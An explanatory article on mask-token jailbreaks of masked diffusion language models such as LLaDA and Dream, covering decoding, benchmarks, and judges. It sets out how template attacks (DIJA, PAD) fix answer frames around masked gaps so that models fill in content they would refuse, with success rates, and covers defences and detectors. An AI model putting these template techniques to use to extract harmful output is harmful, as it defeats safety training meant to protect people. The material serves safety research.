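# Mask-token attacks on diffusion language models and the defences against them

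## How masked diffusion language models write text and how their safety is tested

A masked diffusion language model writes text by filling in blanks. It starts from a row of identical placeholders called mask tokens, written [MASK], and replaces them over several passes, using the text on both sides of each gap. A token is the unit in which language models handle text, and can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Mask-token attacks exploit this way of writing. Someone who controls which positions hold masks, or which words surround them, can get a model to complete content that it would refuse if asked for it directly.

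Unlike masked diffusion models, most chatbots are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right, and each token depends only on those before it. Diffusion came to text from image generation, where a network learns to remove random noise from a picture a little at a time. Words can't be made slightly noisy as pixels can, because there is no halfway point between "cat" and "dog", so text models usually use masking as the noise instead. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) dates the turning point to 2024, when diffusion models for text began to match small autoregressive models in quality. The commercial attraction of diffusion models is speed, since one pass through the network can fill many positions.

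### Generation step by step

Most attacks target a text-generation procedure that comes from LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model built at Renmin University of China and Ant Group and described in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The user's prompt stays unchanged throughout. The software adds an answer region of a chosen length after the prompt and fills it with mask tokens. In each denoising step, the network processes the prompt and answer region together and calculates, for every masked position at once, a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The decoding software then selects the most likely token at each masked position, keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and turns the rest back into masks. The kept tokens become part of the input to the next step, and the process ends when no masks remain.

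The operator chooses the answer length L and the number of steps N. After step k, the answer region holds L × k / N filled positions, rounded down. With six positions and three steps, the model adds two tokens per step. The table shows such a run for the prompt "What do bees make, and from what?" The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 |
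|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [MASK] | [MASK] | [MASK] | [MASK] | [MASK] | [MASK] |
| Step 1, best guess | Bees 0.90 | make 0.71 | honey 0.94 | from 0.40 | wax 0.33 | full stop 0.41 |
| Kept after step 1 | Bees | [MASK] | honey | [MASK] | [MASK] | [MASK] |
| Step 2, best guess | | make 0.92 | | from 0.57 | flower 0.49 | nectar 0.66 |
| Kept after step 2 | Bees | make | honey | [MASK] | [MASK] | nectar |
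| Step 3, best guess | | | | from 0.96 | flower 0.83 | |
| Final answer | Bees | make | honey | from | flower | nectar |

Read in order, the first step's guesses form the false sentence "Bees make honey from wax". They mix two sensible answers, one about honey and wax and one about nectar, because the network predicts each position without taking into account the tokens being chosen for the others. Kuleshov and colleagues give "she sell" as the typical error of this kind. Keeping only the confident guesses reduces such errors. In this example, "wax" disappears after step 1, and by step 3 the word "nectar", to the right of the gap, has made "from flower" nearly certain. An autoregressive model could not have used "nectar" in that way. With more steps, fewer tokens are chosen independently at the same time, but the answer takes longer.

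Once LLaDA keeps a token, such as "Honey" or "Bees", it never masks it again. Its algorithm gives every filled position a confidence of 1, so these committed tokens never rank among the least confident positions, which are turned back into masks. Nie and colleagues use "remasking" to mean discarding fresh predictions, whereas other researchers use it for methods that reopen committed positions. Plain masked diffusion cannot reopen committed positions. Kuleshov and colleagues attribute this limit to training, because the visible words in the training text are always correct and so provide no examples of revision. They describe extensions that do reopen committed positions, which can greatly improve quality. In their comparison, plain masked diffusion scored 0.04 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. A remasking version scored 0.40 with 1,024 steps and 0.66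 with 4,096, while autoregressive generation scored 0.76.

Confidence is one of several rules for choosing what to keep. In the original mathematical formulation, the choice is random. The model Dream uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the candidate probabilities are, and fills the most certain positions first. LLaDA's chat version can also divide the answer region into blocks and complete them from left to right, filling the positions within each block in any order. Safety test results obtained under one of these rules may not hold under another.

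### Training on random gaps

Training starts from complete text. For each example the software draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and replaces every token by a mask with probability t, independently of the others. The network then has to restore the missing tokens. Nie and colleagues minimise the loss

$$\text{loss} = \underset{t,\,x,\,z}{\text{average}}\;\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in G(z)} -\log P(x_i \mid z)\right)$$

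Here x is the original text, z is the same text with some tokens masked, G(z) is the set of masked positions, and P is the probability that the network gives to a token. The sum covers only the positions in G(z), so visible tokens contribute nothing. Each masked position contributes its cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token.

Suppose the training sentence is "Bees make honey from flower nectar", the draw gives t = 0.5, and the masks fall on "make", "from" and "nectar". If the network gives the right words probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 (again invented), the negative logarithms add up to about 1.31, and dividing by 0.5 makes the loss about 2.62. The division keeps lightly masked examples from counting for too little. A six-token sentence has on average 0.6 masked tokens at a rate of 0.1, each weighted by ten, and three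 at a rate of 0.5, each weighted by two, so the average total weight is six in both cases.

BERT, an earlier model, also learned by restoring masked words, but it used a fixed masking rate. A random rate trains the network on every stage of writing, from a blank answer to one with a single gap. It also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, the usual measure for a language model.

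An autoregressive model optimises the likelihood directly, by splitting the probability of a text into a chain:

$$P(\text{text}) = P(x_1)\cdot P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdot P(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots P(x_L \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

An autoregressive model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. It is trained to predict "nectar" from "Bees make honey from flower", but never to predict "honey" from the words that follow it. In masked training, any set of visible words can serve as context for any set of gaps. Nie and colleagues point out that their loss is equivalent to training an autoregressive model over all possible token orders, with each order equally likely.

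A second training stage, supervised fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and good answers, turns the pre-trained network into an assistant. LLaDA was pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on 4.5 million pairs. The loss has the same form in both stages, but during fine-tuning only the answer is masked. Short answers are padded with end-of-sequence tokens, written [EOS], to match the longest answer in their batch. The network learns to predict these tokens like any others, so it can write a short answer in a long answer region by filling the rest with [EOS], which the software removes from the output.

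### Infilling

The answer region can already contain some text when decoding starts. For example, in "The museum opens at [MASK] and closes at six," the model treats the visible words as if it had generated them in earlier steps, and it uses the words on both sides to predict the masked one. "Nine" or "ten" would be likely predictions. If "six" were replaced with "noon", the probabilities should shift towards earlier hours, even though the changed word comes after the gap. The model cannot change the visible words and fills each mask with exactly one token, so whoever prepares the text decides how many tokens the model can add in the gap.

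This is called infilling. *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists three legitimate uses before discussing the risks. A writer can mask one passage of a letter and have the model rewrite it while leaving the rest unchanged. A programmer who needs output in a strict format such as JSON, a notation for structured data, can supply the brackets and field names and mask only the values, so that no bracket is missing. The model can also extract facts from text. Given the sentence "The parcel left Oslo on 3 May" and a form with the fields "origin" and "date", each followed by masks, it replaces the masks with "Oslo" and "3 May".

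An autoregressive model can imitate some of this if its developers train it on rearranged text, or if software restricts which tokens it may choose. A masked diffusion model can do it after ordinary training alone. The same training also leaves it open to template attacks, in which the half-written text is a harmful answer.

### The models that recur in the attack literature

Kuleshov and colleagues describe masked diffusion as the basis of most open-source diffusion language models, and LLaDA as the default target for research because its weights are open. Open weights also matter for attacks, because anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can place masks and fixed words anywhere in its answer region. When a model is behind a commercial interface, the seller decides whether customers can do this.

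In its developers' tests, LLaDA is competitive with Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B on 15 standard benchmarks. They fine-tuned it without reinforcement learning, which many developers use to reward a model for preferred behaviour. LLaDA-1.5 is a later version at the same scale, and LLaDA2.0-mini belongs to the second generation of the family. Dream's developers started with the weights of an autoregressive model and converted it to a diffusion model. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) classes both Dream and LLaDA as masked diffusion models. MMaDA extends the approach to images as well as text. Wen and colleagues, who ran their mask-based attack on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, Dream and MMaDA, describe all four as publicly available.

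According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), DiffusionGemma uses random tokens from its vocabulary as noise instead of masks. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and turns it into text in about 12 passes on average. The model has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time, and Google made it by fine-tuning its autoregressive Gemma 4. Google released it on 10 June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model* (2026).

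DiffusionGemma has no symbol that marks a position as empty, so every word on its canvas stays open to revision. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* contrasts this with masked diffusion, in which a filled position is locked. If later context makes a word on the canvas improbable, the software replaces it with a fresh random token and the model tries again. Once a block of 256 tokens is finished, it becomes fixed context for the next block and can no longer be revised. An attack that depends on mask tokens cannot work on such a model, at least in its original form, and one that depends on committed words staying fixed is much less effective within the canvas. Success rates measured on LLaDA therefore cannot be assumed to apply to DiffusionGemma.

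Two commercial systems, Mercury and Gemini Diffusion, are harder to classify by whether they use masks or random tokens as noise. Inception launched Mercury 2 in February 2026 and sells access through its own interface. Baseten, which hosts the models, names a successor on its page *Mercury 2.5*. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Mercury-2*, attributes the output to "parallel refinement", which could equally describe masks or random tokens. Kuleshov, a senior contributor to the first Mercury report (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, *Mercury*), gives the system's speed in his survey but not its noise process. Google DeepMind says that Gemini Diffusion, an earlier Google system, is also available only through a proprietary interface.

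| Model | Noise | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | mask tokens | open | Nie and colleagues; Kuleshov and colleagues |
| LLaDA-1.5 | mask tokens | open | Wen and colleagues |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | mask tokens, as in the rest of the LLaDA family | open | Kuleshov and colleagues |
| Dream | mask tokens | open | Jeung and colleagues; Wen and colleagues |
| MMaDA | mask tokens | open | Wen and colleagues |
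| Mercury 2 | unclear | closed | Inception |
| Gemini Diffusion | unclear | closed | Google DeepMind |
| DiffusionGemma | random vocabulary tokens | open, Apache 2.0 licence | Google DeepMind |

### Refusals, jailbreaks and benchmarks

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. In masked diffusion models, the resulting refusals form in the first denoising steps. A jailbreak is any manipulation that gets a model trained this way to produce content it would otherwise refuse. The term covers both rewording a request and interfering with the answer region.

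Researchers partly have to guess how much refusal training the recurring models received because, as Jeung and colleagues note, the developers of LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream have not published their alignment pipelines. Wen and colleagues use a lenient definition, counting a model as safety-aligned if its fine-tuning data included safety examples, even when no separate safety stage followed. The effects of this training vary widely. When they gave the models harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench without any attack, a classifier judged 0.0 per cent of Dream's answers harmful, 16.7 per cent of LLaDA-1.5's, 17.7 per cent of LLaDA's and 29.0 per cent of MMaDA's. An attack that raises the rate to 40 per cent therefore has a much larger effect on Dream than on MMaDA.

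Four benchmarks supply most of the test requests. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues in 2024, is a standard collection of harmful behaviours for comparing automated attacks and models' resistance to them. JailbreakBench, from Chao and colleagues in the same year, is an open benchmark for the same purpose, with its own judging guidelines. StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, also consists of requests that a model should refuse, but it scores each answer from 0 to 1, whereas the other two count successes.

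XSTest, from Röttger and colleagues, tests for over-refusal, which is when a model declines harmless prompts. Its harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, as a question about how to kill a computer process does. A defence that refuses every prompt would get a perfect score if it were tested only on harmful ones.

### Three kinds of judge

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful answer. To decide which answers are harmful, researchers use one or more of three automatic methods, since they rarely read thousands of outputs themselves. Wen and colleagues report results from all three methods for the same outputs.

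Keyword judging searches the answer for stock refusal phrases, such as "I can't assist with that", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It needs almost no compute, but it checks only for refusals, not for harmful content, so it counts a model as jailbroken even if it rambles, repeats the question or produces nonsense. When MMaDA was asked directly for HarmBench content, its attack success rate was 87.3 per cent by keywords and 29.0 per cent by classifier.

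Keyword matching can also miss harmful answers. On JailbreakBench the same model, without any attack, scored 25 per cent by keywords and 33 per cent by the benchmark's own judge. Answers that open with an apology and then comply would produce this gap. Wen and colleagues show similar behaviour in LLaDA-1.5. The model refused a sensitive question when given a short answer region, but with a longer one it acknowledged that the topic was sensitive and then produced potentially harmful content.

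In classifier judging, a second language model reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. This method catches empty answers that keyword lists miss, but its verdicts depend on the model used. Wen and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter classifier made for HarmBench to judge answers on that benchmark, and a general 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for JailbreakBench. For StrongREJECT, they used a fine-tuned evaluator and rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

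In the third method, GPT-4o scores each answer for harm from 1 to 5. A refusal or harmless text scores 1, and a highly harmful answer that serves the request scores 5. Only a 5 counts as a successful jailbreak, but Wen and colleagues' results tables give average scores, from which readers cannot work out the success rate. For example, if 77.5 per cent of answers score 5 and the rest score 1, the average is 4.1 and the success rate is 77.5 per cent. The average is also 4.1 if 10 per cent score 5 and the rest score 4, but the success rate is then 10 per cent.

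The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. Wen and colleagues compared their own template attack with ReNeLLM, a prompt-level jailbreak, which changes only the wording of the request. These are their results for LLaDA on HarmBench:

| Judge | Template attack | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 55.5% | 34.2% |
| Mean harm score from GPT-4o, 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

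The template attack is well ahead when scored by the classifier but comes second on the other two measures. At least one figure in the tables is hard to believe. When Dream is given HarmBench requests directly, its keyword rate is 2.8 per cent, its classifier rate is zero and its mean harm score is 2.8. A model that refuses nearly everything should have a mean harm score close to 1, as Dream does on the other two benchmarks, so the repeated 2.8 may be a copying error.

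Scores from different benchmarks are also hard to compare, because both the requests and the judge change. The same template attack on Dream scored 57.5 per cent on HarmBench, 90.0 per cent on JailbreakBench and 49.8 on StrongREJECT. The first two figures are shares of requests, decided by different classifiers, and the third is an average grade. Under keyword judging, the attack scored between 96.6 and 99.0 per cent on all three.

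## Why safety training weakens at masked positions

Wen and colleagues' template attack, DIJA, worked even on Dream, which gave no harmful answers when asked directly for the same HarmBench content. DIJA leaves all of the request's harmful wording undisguised in the prompt and only adds a partly written answer with gaps, so the model had the same evidence of harmful intent in both cases.

Something about the masked positions must therefore weaken safety training. Researchers have offered several explanations, some based on measurements of the models' predictions and others on reasoning about how masked decoding works.

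### Fixed words on both sides of a gap

A harmless example illustrates the first explanation. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a masked diffusion model to decline requests for recipes. When a user asks how to make pancakes and the answer region holds only masks, the model writes "I'm sorry, but I can't share recipes." If the user also supplies half the answer, "Mix the flour with [MASK] and fry the batter in [MASK]," the model will probably fill in "milk" and "butter".

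Wen and colleagues write the probability of the finished text as a product of two parts:

$$P(y \mid p) = \prod_{i \in M} P(y_i \mid p \text{ without position } i)\;\cdot\;\prod_{i \notin M} \delta(y_i = p_i)$$

Here p is the supplied text, including the request, y is the finished text, and M is the set of masked positions. The first product covers the masked positions. If the model gives "milk" a probability of 0.8 and "butter" 0.6, it equals 0.48. The second product covers the fixed words, where δ equals 1 if the finished text keeps the supplied word at that position and 0 otherwise. The pancake sentence keeps every supplied word, so its probability is 0.48 × 1. Any text that begins "I'm sorry" would have to replace "Mix", so its probability is zero, however strongly the developer trained the model to refuse.

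This follows from the decoding rule. The model could still refuse inside a gap, but a one-token gap is too short for a refusal. A ten-token gap would be long enough, but the result would read "Mix the flour with I'm sorry, but I can't share recipes and fry the batter in butter". Training text contains very few sentences like that, so a network trained to restore missing words should prefer "milk". This preference is a plausible conjecture. Wen and colleagues argue for it from the model's design, and DIJA's success rate is what one would expect if they were right.

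The formula describes a single pass. Over several steps, "milk" would become context for the remaining gap. In a harmful template, each filled gap would likewise add harmful context for the next.

The order in which the model fills gaps seems to matter little. Jeung and colleagues ran DIJA under five decoding rules, including left to right, right to left and random order. DIJA's success rate ranged from 76.9 to 84.4 per cent on LLaDA and from 80.6 to 87.5 per cent on Dream. Their set-up differs from that of Wen and colleagues, so only the comparison between orders is informative here. Even when the model fills gaps from left to right, it sees the fixed words to the right of each one. These results therefore fit the two-sided explanation, but they don't isolate it. To isolate it, researchers would have to hide the words after each gap and count how many more refusals appear.

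### Safety training mainly changes the first predictions

Ordinary refusal training gives a model little practice with half-written harmful answers. Training masks parts of complete refusals, so every word left visible in the answer region belongs to a refusal. The model learns to finish a refusal that has already begun, and to start one when the answer region is blank.

Jeung and colleagues tested how far the effect of safety training reaches into an answer. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single position in the answer it is

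$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where P(v) is the probability that the safety-tuned model gives to token v, Q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

Suppose that at the start of its answer, the recipe-declining model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and "Mix" 0.2, while its base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is then about 1.36. After "Mix the flour with", the tuned model gives "milk" 0.70 and "water" 0.30, and the base model gives them 0.65 and 0.35. The divergence here is about 0.006, so the two models are hard to tell apart from this position alone.

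Jeung and colleagues had LLaDA-Base, the version without instruction tuning, write a harmful answer to each of 150 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. They then masked these answers and revealed them one token at a time. Before revealing each token, they measured how far LLaDA-Base's prediction for that position diverged from the predictions of LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5. In all three orders they tested (left to right, most confident first, and random), the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly.

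This procedure reproduces the situation in a template attack, where harmful words are already in place and the model predicts the rest. Under those conditions, the tuned models soon predicted much the same words as the untuned one.

A small divergence does not prove that safety training has stopped working. As more of a text becomes visible, the next word gets easier to guess, and any two competent models tend to agree. They would probably agree on "butter" at the end of the pancake sentence even if neither had received safety training. A control with harmless prompts and answers would show how much of the fall in divergence comes from this, but Jeung and colleagues report none. The high starting values are also ambiguous, because fine-tuning taught LLaDA to write like an assistant, which changes the opening words of harmless answers too. KL divergence adds up all such differences without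 showing which words caused them. The test also covers only the LLaDA family, so it provides no direct evidence about Dream.

Two further results support the safety interpretation. After Jeung and colleagues retrained LLaDA-1.5 with their own defence, A2D, its predictions stayed far from the base model's even late in the answer, so the late agreement is not inevitable. They also gave LLaDA additional standard refusal training, which teaches a model to write whole refusals. This cut the success rate of simple, fixed attack prompts from 14.6 to 5.0 per cent, but the rate for DIJA, which starts with harmful text already in the answer, fell only from 82.9 to 79.6 per cent. On Dream, DIJA's rate rose from 84.4 to 85.4 per cent.

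Jeung and colleagues adapted their test from Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training in autoregressive models mostly affects the first few tokens. The first tokens are always at the left end of the answer in those models, but in a masked diffusion model they can be anywhere, depending on which positions the decoding rule fills first.

### Refusals form early

In *Re-Mask and Redirect*, Singh (2026) examined the partial outputs of LLaDA and Dream at step 16 of 64 in generation. By then LLaDA had committed 8.5 refusal tokens on average, and Dream 3.1. LLaDA had written "I'm sorry, but I can't" for 90.9 per cent of the harmful prompts, and Dream had written "I'm sorry, but I" for 72 per cent. LLaDA's average is roughly the length of its opening phrase in tokens, so the count seems to reflect that one phrase.

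Committing more refusal tokens does not make a model safer. Dream commits fewer than LLaDA, yet it refused more reliably when Wen and colleagues asked both models directly for harmful content.

In ordinary generation, an early apology steers the rest of the answer towards refusal, because the model uses context from both sides to predict each remaining position. A template attack puts its own words in the answer region before the model has committed any tokens, so the apology may never form.

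One of Singh's own controls suggests that Singh goes too far in calling the permanence of committed tokens the "single load-bearing assumption" of safety in these models. When Singh turned the opening of LLaDA's refusal back into masks and changed nothing else, the model refused again. It put "I" back in the first position with 78.7 per cent confidence, and only 3.2 per cent of the tokens differed from the undisturbed answer. Harmful answers, defined as those an AI judge scored 4 or 5 out of 5, followed 4.4 per cent of requests for LLaDA and none for Dream.

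So the models can still produce a refusal well after the first few steps. The reason is unclear, but Singh cleared only the beginning of the answer, so later words of the original refusal may have helped. The result still helps to interpret the KL test, because late predictions resembled those of an untuned model when the visible words came from a harmful answer but returned to a refusal when the surrounding words came from one. The visible text may therefore matter more than the number of steps already taken.

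Singh's count describes how tuned models behave while generating. It does not show which tokens developers should focus on in training, and Singh considers it compatible with Xie and colleagues' finding that tokens in the middle of an answer matter more in training.

### Energy as a measure of refusal

In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to explain all known attacks in one framework. They picture possible answers in two basins, one safe and one harmful, with an energy barrier between them. Safety training steers answers to harmful requests into the safe basin, and an attack succeeds by getting the answer across the barrier.

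"Energy" here is a score that they calculate from the model's predictions. At each masked position, they add up the probabilities of 36 refusal tokens, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and separately those of 32 compliance tokens, such as "sure" and "here". The energy gap is the sum of the logarithms of the ratios:

$$\Delta E = \sum_{i \in M} \log\frac{R_i}{C_i}$$

R and C are the total refusal and compliance probabilities at position i. Suppose an answer has two masked positions. At the first, refusal words have a total probability of 0.20 and compliance words 0.02, which contributes about 2.3. At the second, the totals are 0.03 and 0.06, which contributes about −0.7. The gap is the sum, about 1.6, and a positive value counts as safe. Bach and colleagues use the word lists as a substitute for comparing the probability that the finished answer is safe with the probability that it is harmful.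 The direct comparison would require adding up the probabilities of an impossibly large number of texts.

They ran LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B under seven conditions. Two were harmless and used 200 everyday instructions and 250 XSTest prompts. The other five each used 920 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, a similar collection:

- the requests on their own
- DIJA
- PAD, a second template attack
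- an early and a late version of a trajectory attack that replaces the model's predictions with words from a harmful answer

Together these make 5,050 prompts per model.

When the researchers made harmful requests directly, the average gap stayed above zero throughout generation. With DIJA and PAD, it started near zero and then became negative. The gap partly recovered after the early trajectory attack but not after the late one. These averages group prompts by condition, not outcome, and the models refused only 60 to 80 per cent of the direct requests, so the curve for refusals also includes many answers that were not refusals.

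Bach and colleagues also measured the ratio of refusal to compliance words on the first pass, before the model had filled any position. The table gives the AUROC for each condition, which is the probability that a random prompt from that condition had a higher ratio than a random harmless prompt. A value of 0.5 means that the ratio separates the two groups no better than chance.

| Condition | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
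|---|---|---|
| Harmful request put directly | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Late trajectory attack | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PAD | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| DIJA | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Another table in the paper gives 0.86 and 0.90 for direct requests, so the figures are approximate, but the contrast with DIJA is still large. Under DIJA, the models usually leaned less towards refusal than they did on harmless prompts, starting from the first pass. The template had therefore suppressed refusal before decoding began, rather than refusal fading over many steps, as the KL test might suggest. The trajectory attack scores the same as a direct request because it had not yet changed anything.

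Grammar may partly explain this. "Sorry" rarely fits in the middle of a sentence, but "here" and "step", which are both on the compliance list, often do. A ratio could therefore be low because of which words fit the gap grammatically, even if the model treats the request no differently. This would still be consistent with the first explanation, that the fixed words leave no natural place for a refusal.

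#### Does the energy gap cause the harmful answers?

Bach and colleagues compare conditions and vary the strength of the attacks, but they never change the gap directly. When they weakened PAD far enough to escape their detectors on LLaDA, the model produced only truncated fragments. This shows that the disturbance in the predictions and the harmful output tend to occur together, but a stronger template could produce both without one causing the other. To test causation, researchers would have to change the probability of refusal words without changing the visible text.

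Other results suggest that the gap indicates refusal but does not cause it. Harmless prompts also have a positive gap. On LLaDA it averaged 1.10 per masked position in 64-token answers and 0.51 in 512-token answers, so zero does not mark the point where a model switches from refusing to helping. LLaDA also refused 73 per cent of 315 harmful prompts in Chinese, although the English word lists barely detected these refusals. The full detector flagged 78.4 per cent of direct harmful requests in English but 6.0 per cent of those in Chinese. With word lists taken from LLaDA's Chinese output, the first-pass ratio again separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.962.

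The paper's main theorem concerns kinetic energy, which measures how fast the predicted probabilities change during generation. If the gap falls from +δ to −δ between times t₁ and t₂, the kinetic energy K over that interval must satisfy

$$K \geq \frac{4\delta^2}{(t_2 - t_1)\cdot m \cdot G^2}$$

where m is the largest number of masked positions during the interval and G is the greatest sensitivity of any position's log ratio to a change in the predictions. Doubling δ makes the minimum four times as large. An attack that starts deep in the safe basin must therefore cause rapid changes, which software might detect.

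The converse of the theorem does not hold, because a difficult but harmless answer can also involve rapid changes. The theorem is weakest for template attacks, which start with a gap near zero, so δ is small and the required minimum is almost zero.

The measurements differ between models as well. On LLaDA, the speed at which the gap fell did not pick out template attacks, with an AUROC of 0.39 for PAD and 0.28 for DIJA. A measure of change across the whole vocabulary did much better, at 0.90 and 0.89. For PAD on Dream, the speed of the fall did better, scoring 0.98 against 0.52 for the whole-vocabulary measure. The framework gives researchers useful things to measure, but so far no single one explains attacks on both models.

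### Parallel decoding still allows checks between steps

Wen and colleagues argue that parallel decoding is another cause because it removes "the opportunity to intervene during generation". With an autoregressive model, software can reject a harmful token before the model writes the next one.

The paper's claim holds within a single denoising step, because the network predicts all the gaps independently. But generation usually takes many steps, as the paper's own description of LLaDA shows. A run of 64 steps produces 63 unfinished answers before the final one. Software can inspect each of them and stop the run. It can also remask some tokens so that the model predicts them again, as the defence DiffuGuard does.

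Jeung and colleagues demonstrated a check of this kind. Their A2D training makes a model give [EOS] a high probability when harmful text appears, and software can read that probability at every step. In one example, the probability started low and rose sharply as the answer turned harmful, and the answer then ended.

The signals that Bach and colleagues use need no retraining, because they come from probabilities that the model already calculates. How well they work depends heavily on the model. With thresholds set so that at most 10 per cent of harmless prompts would trigger an alarm, the combined detector caught 91 per cent of PAD prompts and 70 per cent of DIJA prompts on Dream, but only 26 and 20 per cent on LLaDA. A version trained on labelled examples raised the LLaDA figures to about 57 and 54 per cent. Detection on LLaDA also worsened as answers got longer, falling from 82 per cent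 of direct harmful requests with 64-token answers to 32 per cent with 512-token answers.

Template attacks do not depend on filling several gaps at once. Bach and colleagues had their models commit only one token per step, and PAD still produced harmful answers. They also see an advantage in masked decoding, because a masked diffusion model predicts the same position repeatedly before committing it, and software can monitor how those predictions change. An autoregressive model predicts each position only once. Singh also cites work by He and colleagues in which denoising gradually suppressed unsafe content.

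The fixed words hinder refusal more than the parallel filling does. An autoregressive model that has begun a harmful answer can still break off and write "but I can't continue". In the pancake example, the words "and fry the batter in" already occupy the place where such a refusal would go. Software outside the model can stop the run at any step, but an operator who uses fewer steps for speed has fewer chances to check.

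## Attacks that supply a partly masked answer

A template attack pairs an openly harmful request with a partly written answer. The attacker writes the headings, labels or linking phrases and puts masks where the substance belongs. In a harmless example, the template for a marmalade request might read "Use [MASK] oranges and boil the peel for [MASK] minutes." The visible words give a cook almost no information. The model fills in the quantities because those words leave no natural place for a refusal.

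Wen and colleagues tested which parts of this arrangement matter by removing them from DIJA one at a time. These are their results for LLaDA on HarmBench, as scored by the benchmark's classifier:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete attack | 55.5% |
| One generic frame for every request | 54.8% |
| Masks without a frame | 16.8% |
| Frame without masks | 14.0% |
| Request alone | 17.7% |

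If either the frame or the masks are removed, DIJA does no better than asking directly. A language model normally writes a frame for each request, but replacing all of these with one generic frame reduced the attack's success by less than a percentage point. The test covers only one model and one benchmark, but it makes it unlikely that DIJA works through persuasive wording.

### Fixed frames

The two earliest attacks of this kind, DIJA and PAD, appeared in July 2025. DIJA gives a language model a few examples and has it turn each request into a template with masked gaps. The DIJA figures quoted so far come from templates written by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o write the templates, which raised the classifier-judged success rate on HarmBench by 0.5 to 4.5 points. The table shows the GPT-4o results.

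| Model | HarmBench, keywords | HarmBench, classifier | JailbreakBench, classifier | StrongREJECT, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 98.0% | 60.0% | 81.0% | 62.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 99.3% | 58.8% | 82.0% | 63.3 |
| Dream | 99.0% | 60.5% | 88.0% | 52.2 |
| MMaDA | 99.0% | 47.3% | 81.0% | 47.6 |

On HarmBench, the keyword judge and the classifier differ by 38 to 52 points. A template leaves little room for a refusal phrase, so a keyword success rate near 100 per cent is almost guaranteed. An answer such as "Use some oranges and boil the peel for several minutes" contains no refusal, but it is too vague to be useful. A harmful answer that was equally vague would count as a success under the keyword judge but probably not under the classifier.

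Some of the difference between the judges' scores comes from HarmBench. When Wen and colleagues gave LLaDA the HarmBench requests without any attack, 49.8 per cent of the answers contained no refusal phrase, but the classifier judged only 17.7 per cent harmful. On JailbreakBench both figures were zero, and the judges' scores differ by only 12 to 19 percentage points under attack.

Over three runs of DIJA with freshly written templates, the classifier rate on HarmBench varied by no more than 1.3 points on any of the four models. Wen and colleagues also used DIJA to attack three diffusion models built for programming (two versions of DiffuCoder and one of Dream-Coder). The classifier rate on HarmBench for these models was 14.5 to 30.8 per cent with direct requests and 46.5 to 52.8 per cent with DIJA.

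PAD uses an even sparser frame. To design it, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models*, collected answers from jailbroken autoregressive models and masked the sensitive and rare words. Connectors, the words and labels that put a list or an argument in order, were the most likely to remain. PAD places a few of these at intervals through an otherwise masked answer region.

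Connectors carry no harmful information, but they indicate what kind of text surrounds them. If "finally" appears near the end of an answer about marmalade, the masks before it probably stand for a series of instructions, a form that refusals seldom take. The model conditions on "finally" from the first denoising step.

Zhang and colleagues compared four sets of connectors on requests from AdvBench, with a Gemini model as judge. They also tested an attack that fixed only an agreeable opening phrase, which is the closest equivalent to prefilling.

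| Model | Request alone | Opening phrase only | Best connector set | Other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Base | 0% | 34% | 90% | 20–48% |
| LLaDA-Instruct | 6% | 70% | 86% | 18–74% |
| MMaDA-Base | 58% | 88% | 91% | 58–76% |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 48% | 52% | 97% | 76–82% |

The 97 per cent in the paper's abstract is the highest of these results. It comes from MMaDA-MixCoT, which already complied with 48 per cent of direct requests. On LLaDA-Instruct, two sets with nearly the same meaning scored 74 and 18 per cent, so wording matters far more than the explanation above suggests. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

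Two of the four models are also base models, which have had no instruction tuning. LLaDA-Base probably scores zero on direct requests because it fails to answer at all, so PAD's 90 per cent on that model shows that connectors can draw out an answer, but not that they overcome a refusal. Only the two instruction-tuned models provide evidence about overcoming refusals.

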